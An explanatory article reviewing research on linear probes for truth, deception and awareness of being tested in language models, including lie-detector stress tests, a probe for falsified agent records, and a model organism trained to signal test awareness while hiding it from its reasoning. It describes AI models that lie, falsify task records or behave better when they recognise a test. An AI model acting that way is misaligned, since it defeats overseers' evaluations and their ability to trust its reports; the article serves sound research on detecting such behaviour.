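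The gradient's predictions are accurate only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed hidden states along a feature's direction by five times its highest observed activation, most predictions were off by more than half. Even an accurate prediction doesn't show whether the network normally uses a route or leaves it dormant. In the copying network, the gradient correctly predicts that raising the second number by 1 will raise the output by 2, but the network never raises that number on its own.

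## Do probes for truth, deception and test awareness measure what their names say?

Probes for truth, deception and test awareness often don't measure what their names say. They usually separate the examples researchers labelled for them, but many do much worse, or give reversed results, on data where the label no longer correlates with some other property, such as the format of the prompt. The best recent truth probes still do fairly well on such data. The evidence for test-awareness probes is much weaker.

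### When two properties share a label

Researchers train a truth probe on a set of true and false statements. The true statements also differ from the false ones in wording, topic and familiarity, and the probe may learn any of these differences. For example, the training data might contain many statements like the first two below and none like the last two.

| Statement | True? | Would most people accept it? |
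|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes |
| Venus takes longer to spin once than to orbit the Sun | Yes | No |

A probe for truth and a probe for popular opinion would both score 100 percent on the training data and on any number of new statements about cities. On the last two statements, only the truth probe would be right. Hewitt and Liang's control task wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model may represent popular opinion and the probe may be reading it accurately.

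The unwanted property is called a confounder, and the usual check is a transfer test on data where the confounder does not match the label. Such data are hard to find for truth. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*) point out that researchers can label only settled, unambiguous claims. Among those, the true claims are largely the same as the ones that are easy to verify online, or that scientists or most Westerners accept. Nobody can label claims about free will or the economy in 2050, although a belief detector would be most interesting there.

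### Truth probes

Early truth probes transferred poorly to negated statements. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Penguins can fly", but not on negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes may have learned whether the things a sentence mentions usually go together, which is a good guide to truth only in sentences without negation.

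Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether in 2022. Their method presents each claim twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a probe that minimises

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's outputs for the two versions. The first term penalizes outputs that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes outputs of 0.5 for both versions. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

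This formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that exactly one of the two versions has can bring the loss to zero, including "most Westerners would accept this". Levinstein and Herrmann made this objection in 2023, as did Farquhar and colleagues, who showed that unsupervised probes can pick up prominent features unrelated to truth.

Current truth probes are trained on labeled statements, usually including negated ones. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested such probes on 15 open models and five datasets, and found that the probes on two different models both accepted 9.1 percent of false claims. The rate was higher for the models' own yes-or-no answers, at 13.3 percent, after the researchers adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did.

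The rate depends on each probe's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation ρ between their errors:

both accept a false claim = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two probes each label 20 percent of false claims as true and their errors are independent, both will mislabel the same 4 percent. With a correlation of 0.28, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found, that overlap is 8.5 percent. The models' answers had a similar correlation of 0.25, so the probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were more independent.

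The probes may share these errors because the models learned the same misconception, in which case both probes correctly detect what the models represent as true. Or both probes may respond to text that merely sounds familiar. Gorbett and colleagues do not rule out either explanation.

Checking a probe for contradictions catches only some of its errors. If the probe labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72" as true, one label must be wrong, and a researcher can see this without knowing which claim is true. But if it labels only the false claim as true, its answers are consistent and the check misses the error. On three of the datasets, among the cases where both probes labeled the same false claim as true, both also labeled the true claim as false 23 to 73 percent of the time. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent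 answers whether or not they are right.

They also tried to detect the shared errors with another classifier. Its AUROC was 0.82 within a dataset, but only 0.64 to 0.66 when they trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth. The truth probes needed new thresholds on each unseen dataset because their scores had shifted, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for film reviews as for statements about cities.

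Truth probes can also disagree with other measures of what a model believes. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that described invented companies and products as real. They then used two methods to check whether the models had also started to treat unrelated made-up things as real. They asked the models to complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", and they applied a truth probe trained on unrelated facts.

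Both measures showed that Qwen3-14B distinguished real things from made-up ones less clearly after the usual fine-tuning method. The gap between their probabilities of being real fell from 87 to 31 percentage points in the model's completions, and from 30 to 10 points according to the probe. In the completions, the gap shrank mainly because made-up things became more credible. According to the probe, it shrank mainly because real things became less credible, falling from 76 to 60 percent, while made-up things rose only from 45 to 50 percent. The two measures can't both be accurate readings of one belief. Fine-tuning may also have changed the format of the hidden states, which would weaken the probe's signal even if the model's beliefs stayed the same.

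### Deception probes

On the usual definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A deception probe should therefore detect a mismatch between what a model states and what it believes, which is harder to label than truth. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built three linear probes for this in 2025, each with different training data:

- **Instructions:** the model reads factual statements after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest.
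- **Role-play:** a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- **Self-description:** the model reads the question "Are you being deceptive?" followed by "Yes" or "No", and the difference between the two hidden states gives the probe's direction. The researchers reversed this direction because that worked better in their tests.

The instruction is an obvious confounder in the first design. The statements are the same true scientific facts under both instructions, so the "dishonest" examples are true statements that follow an instruction to lie. A probe could get every training example right by learning to detect the instruction.

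Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) reproduced these probes and several others in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had three language models answer about 1,500 yes-or-no questions, first as a normal assistant and then as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as a normal assistant. In one test, each answer appeared under the prompt that had produced it. In another, true and false answers both appeared under the character's prompt, so a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart.

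Three further tests set truth against a possible confounder:

- **Likelihood:** examples earlier in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer the more probable one.
- **Character's belief:** the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't ask the model to express that belief.
- **Compliance:** the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong one, "[11]", follows it.

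The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe ranks false answers above true ones. The "Did you lie?" probe reads the model's hidden state while the model answers that follow-up question.

| Probe | Original prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
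| Self-description | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truth probe adapted for chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The instructions probe lost all its accuracy when true and false answers shared a prompt, as we would expect if it detects the prompt. The role-play probe kept more of its accuracy. On the compliance test, all the earlier probes except the self-description probe scored below chance. The adapted truth probe ranked a wrong answer that followed instructions above a right answer that did not about 90 percent of the time.

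Von Klinski and colleagues trained their new probe on simple facts, but added questions where the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. They labelled each possible answer as correct or incorrect, so obedience no longer correlated with truth. This design partly explains the perfect scores on the last three tests. The score of 0.976 under a shared prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters. Other confounders probably remain. In a different model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 under a shared prompt.

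Whether a low score in these tests is a failure depends on what a lie detector is for. An actor who plays a flat-earther isn't lying, and when a model plays a character, a probe that follows the character's beliefs might accurately measure what the model is treating as true in that conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues reply that users receive the same false information whatever the model's internal reason for producing it. That is a good argument for the probe they recommend, but that probe detects conflict with the normal assistant's knowledge, so it is closer to a truth probe than to a detector of deceptive intent.

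In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979 on records of agent tasks that Google's Gemini had carried out. The probe read the hidden states of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed the records. It therefore had no access to Gemini's internal state, including any beliefs or intentions, and can only have detected signs of falsification in the text as GLM represented it. This may still be useful for auditing.

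Despite its high AUROC, the probe missed many falsified runs when the threshold was set to keep false alarms rare. At a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the falsified runs, and at 1 percent it caught only 18.9 percent. If false alarms are independent, the 2 percent threshold would raise at least one in about a third of harmless 20-turn runs.

### Probes for awareness of being tested

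A model that recognises a safety test might behave better in the test than it does in real use. Researchers usually check whether a model has recognised a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that it hasn't. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5 percent of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent.

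A probe might detect that a model is aware of being tested even when the model doesn't say so. The standard training method contrasts benchmark questions with ordinary chat requests, but these also differ in format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from whether a prompt is a test by rewriting chat requests as benchmark questions and using opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that two probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified as tests.

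| Training data | Benchmark questions | Informal test prompts | Chat requests | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and third kinds only | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| All four kinds | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

Rewriting chat requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect on the standard probe (first row), so the probe was detecting the layout of a benchmark question rather than its style.

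Devbunova concludes that training on all four kinds lets a probe learn the real difference between testing and use. But both kinds of chat request come from one collection of conversations, ShareGPT, while the test prompts come from four other datasets. The second probe could therefore have learned to recognise the sources instead, especially since the opening line of an everyday dialogue gives a model little reason to suspect a test. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test, which is hard to reconcile with a general ability to detect testing.

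Controls for format can go wrong too. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell deductive, inductive and abductive problems apart in Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 33.5 percent, or chance, after they removed the linear effects of format from the hidden states. They conclude that the probe had relied entirely on format. But each type of problem came from its own dataset, and the dataset's name was one of the format features they removed. Removing it makes the average hidden state nearly the same for all three types, and by the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then do much better than a constant guess. Accuracy would therefore have collapsed even if the model represented types of reasoning, so the experiment can't establish whether the probe relied on format or type of reasoning.

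Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They trained probes on questions that resembled either tests or real use, then tested them on reworded versions of other questions from the same set. The probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98, while the accuracy of one model's own answers (Gemma 2 9B) fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent. The probes therefore don't depend on exact wording, but they might still depend on topic, which rewording doesn't change.

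Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of test awareness across up to 36 models. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. The strength of the probe's signal correlated at −0.11 with how well a model could identify tests when asked. By Campbell and Fiske's standard, different measures of one trait should correlate substantially, so these six probably don't all measure the same trait.

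Adding the probe's direction to three layers of Llama 3.1 8B changed how often harmful requests succeeded by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. Pushing the model towards "test" made it less safe. But telling models that a grader would assess their response lowered compliance with harmful requests by 4.8 points on average across 35 models. Llama 3.1 8B may differ from that average. Still, one would expect a direction that represents awareness of a test to have the same effect as telling the model about one.

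### A model with a known hidden state

All these experiments lack a label for whether the model noticed the test on a given prompt. Asking it changes the input, and the source of a prompt doesn't show what the model made of it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create such a label. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a property they want to study. They built theirs from Qwen3.5-27B:

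1. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that print a section sign (§) in their answers whenever they believe they are being tested.
2. They trained it on edited examples so that it stopped mentioning tests, or the sign, in its reasoning but still printed the sign in its answers.
3. They built the probes on the original model, which knew nothing about the sign, and checked whether they could predict from the new model's hidden states that the sign was coming.

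Such a label lets a researcher count a probe's misses as well as its hits. Otherwise, a low reading could mean either that the model detected nothing or that the probe missed what the model detected.

The sign does respond to information about testing. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model printed it 5.0 percent of the time by default and 94.3 percent of the time when the prompt described the conversation as a test. When the prompt stated that the conversation was not a test, the rate was below 1 percent on every dataset where the researchers tried that prompt.

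Ten linear probes were compared with two newer methods, the Jacobian lens and an activation oracle. The oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions in plain language about a hidden state inserted into it. The table gives AUROCs for the best version of each method, measured just before the model starts reasoning. WildChat contains real user conversations, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the last two datasets contain prompts designed to study test awareness.

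| Method | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

No method was reliable, and these figures overstate how well the methods performed. The researchers picked the best of ten probes, the best of 22 versions of the lens and the best of 18 versions of the oracle by their scores on these same four datasets, so the ranking of the methods means little. An accident of wording also inflates or distorts the BBH scores. Every BBH prompt begins with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

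One of the weaker probes still controlled the model well. Adding its direction at six layers raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2 percent. As a detector, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar pattern with a plural feature in Pythia. Switching the feature on changed the verb, but its ordinary activity followed the wrong noun.

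Donnelly and colleagues regard their model as an easy case because it reacts to conspicuous cues, which makes the failures more worrying. But the results may not carry over to other models. The extra training may have moved the relevant information to directions that probes built on the original model can't read. The model also has to prepare to print a sign, unlike an ordinary model that doesn't mention a test.

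The label also covers less than its name suggests. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that it was looking at a test question (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on those where it had remarked on an evaluator's intentions (−0.09). On two sets of tasks for AI agents, the model printed the sign at most 6.3 percent of the time, even when told that it was being tested. A method that detected suspicion about an evaluator's motives could therefore score badly in this experiment and still work elsewhere. The experiment provides ground truth about the sign, but somewhat weaker evidence about test awareness.

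### What would make it a representation, or a belief?

Philosophers have proposed criteria for when an internal state deserves such a name. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for belief, each of which a model can meet to some degree:

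- **Accuracy:** the readings are mostly right on claims where the model should know the answer.
- **Coherence:** they are logically consistent and don't change when a claim is reworded.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading works in every domain.
- **Use:** the representation guides what the model does.

The two proposals differ in how general a representation must be. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a state that a model uses only for questions about cities could count as a representation of truth for that task, but it would fail the other proposal's test of uniformity. *Representation in large language models* (2025) criticises this dependence on tasks because it makes claims about representation less general, and so less useful as explanations.

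Truth probes meet the accuracy criterion on settled facts. They partly meet the coherence criterion, though researchers often train them to be consistent. Their uniformity is doubtful because their scores shift on unseen datasets. However, the new probe of von Klinski and colleagues had an AUROC of at least 0.900 on each of three models in both of their persona tests. There is some evidence of use, since 18 percent of Gemma 2's answers changed when Tiwari and colleagues deleted a truth direction from the model.

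Probes for test awareness do worse. They carry information about the format of benchmarks, but they detect awareness itself poorly in the one model where researchers could check, and they work better on some datasets than others. The steering experiments show that some of the probes' directions can affect behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily uses them. If lying depends on belief, validating a deception probe also requires first measuring what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues had to use the model's repeated answers as a substitute for that measurement.

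None of these experiments directly tests Harding's criterion of misrepresentation. The criterion matters because carrying information may not be enough for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. But a belief can be false. Harding's reason for the criterion is that representation should explain a model's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* objects that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself, so a test for representation needn't include misrepresentation.

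Even on that view, examining errors would be a good way to find out what a probe measures. The falsehoods that Gorbett and colleagues' probes consistently accepted are natural cases to start with. If a model reasons from such a falsehood in its other answers, the model is probably mistaken and the probe has read it correctly. If the model's other answers rely on the truth, the probe is more likely to be wrong.
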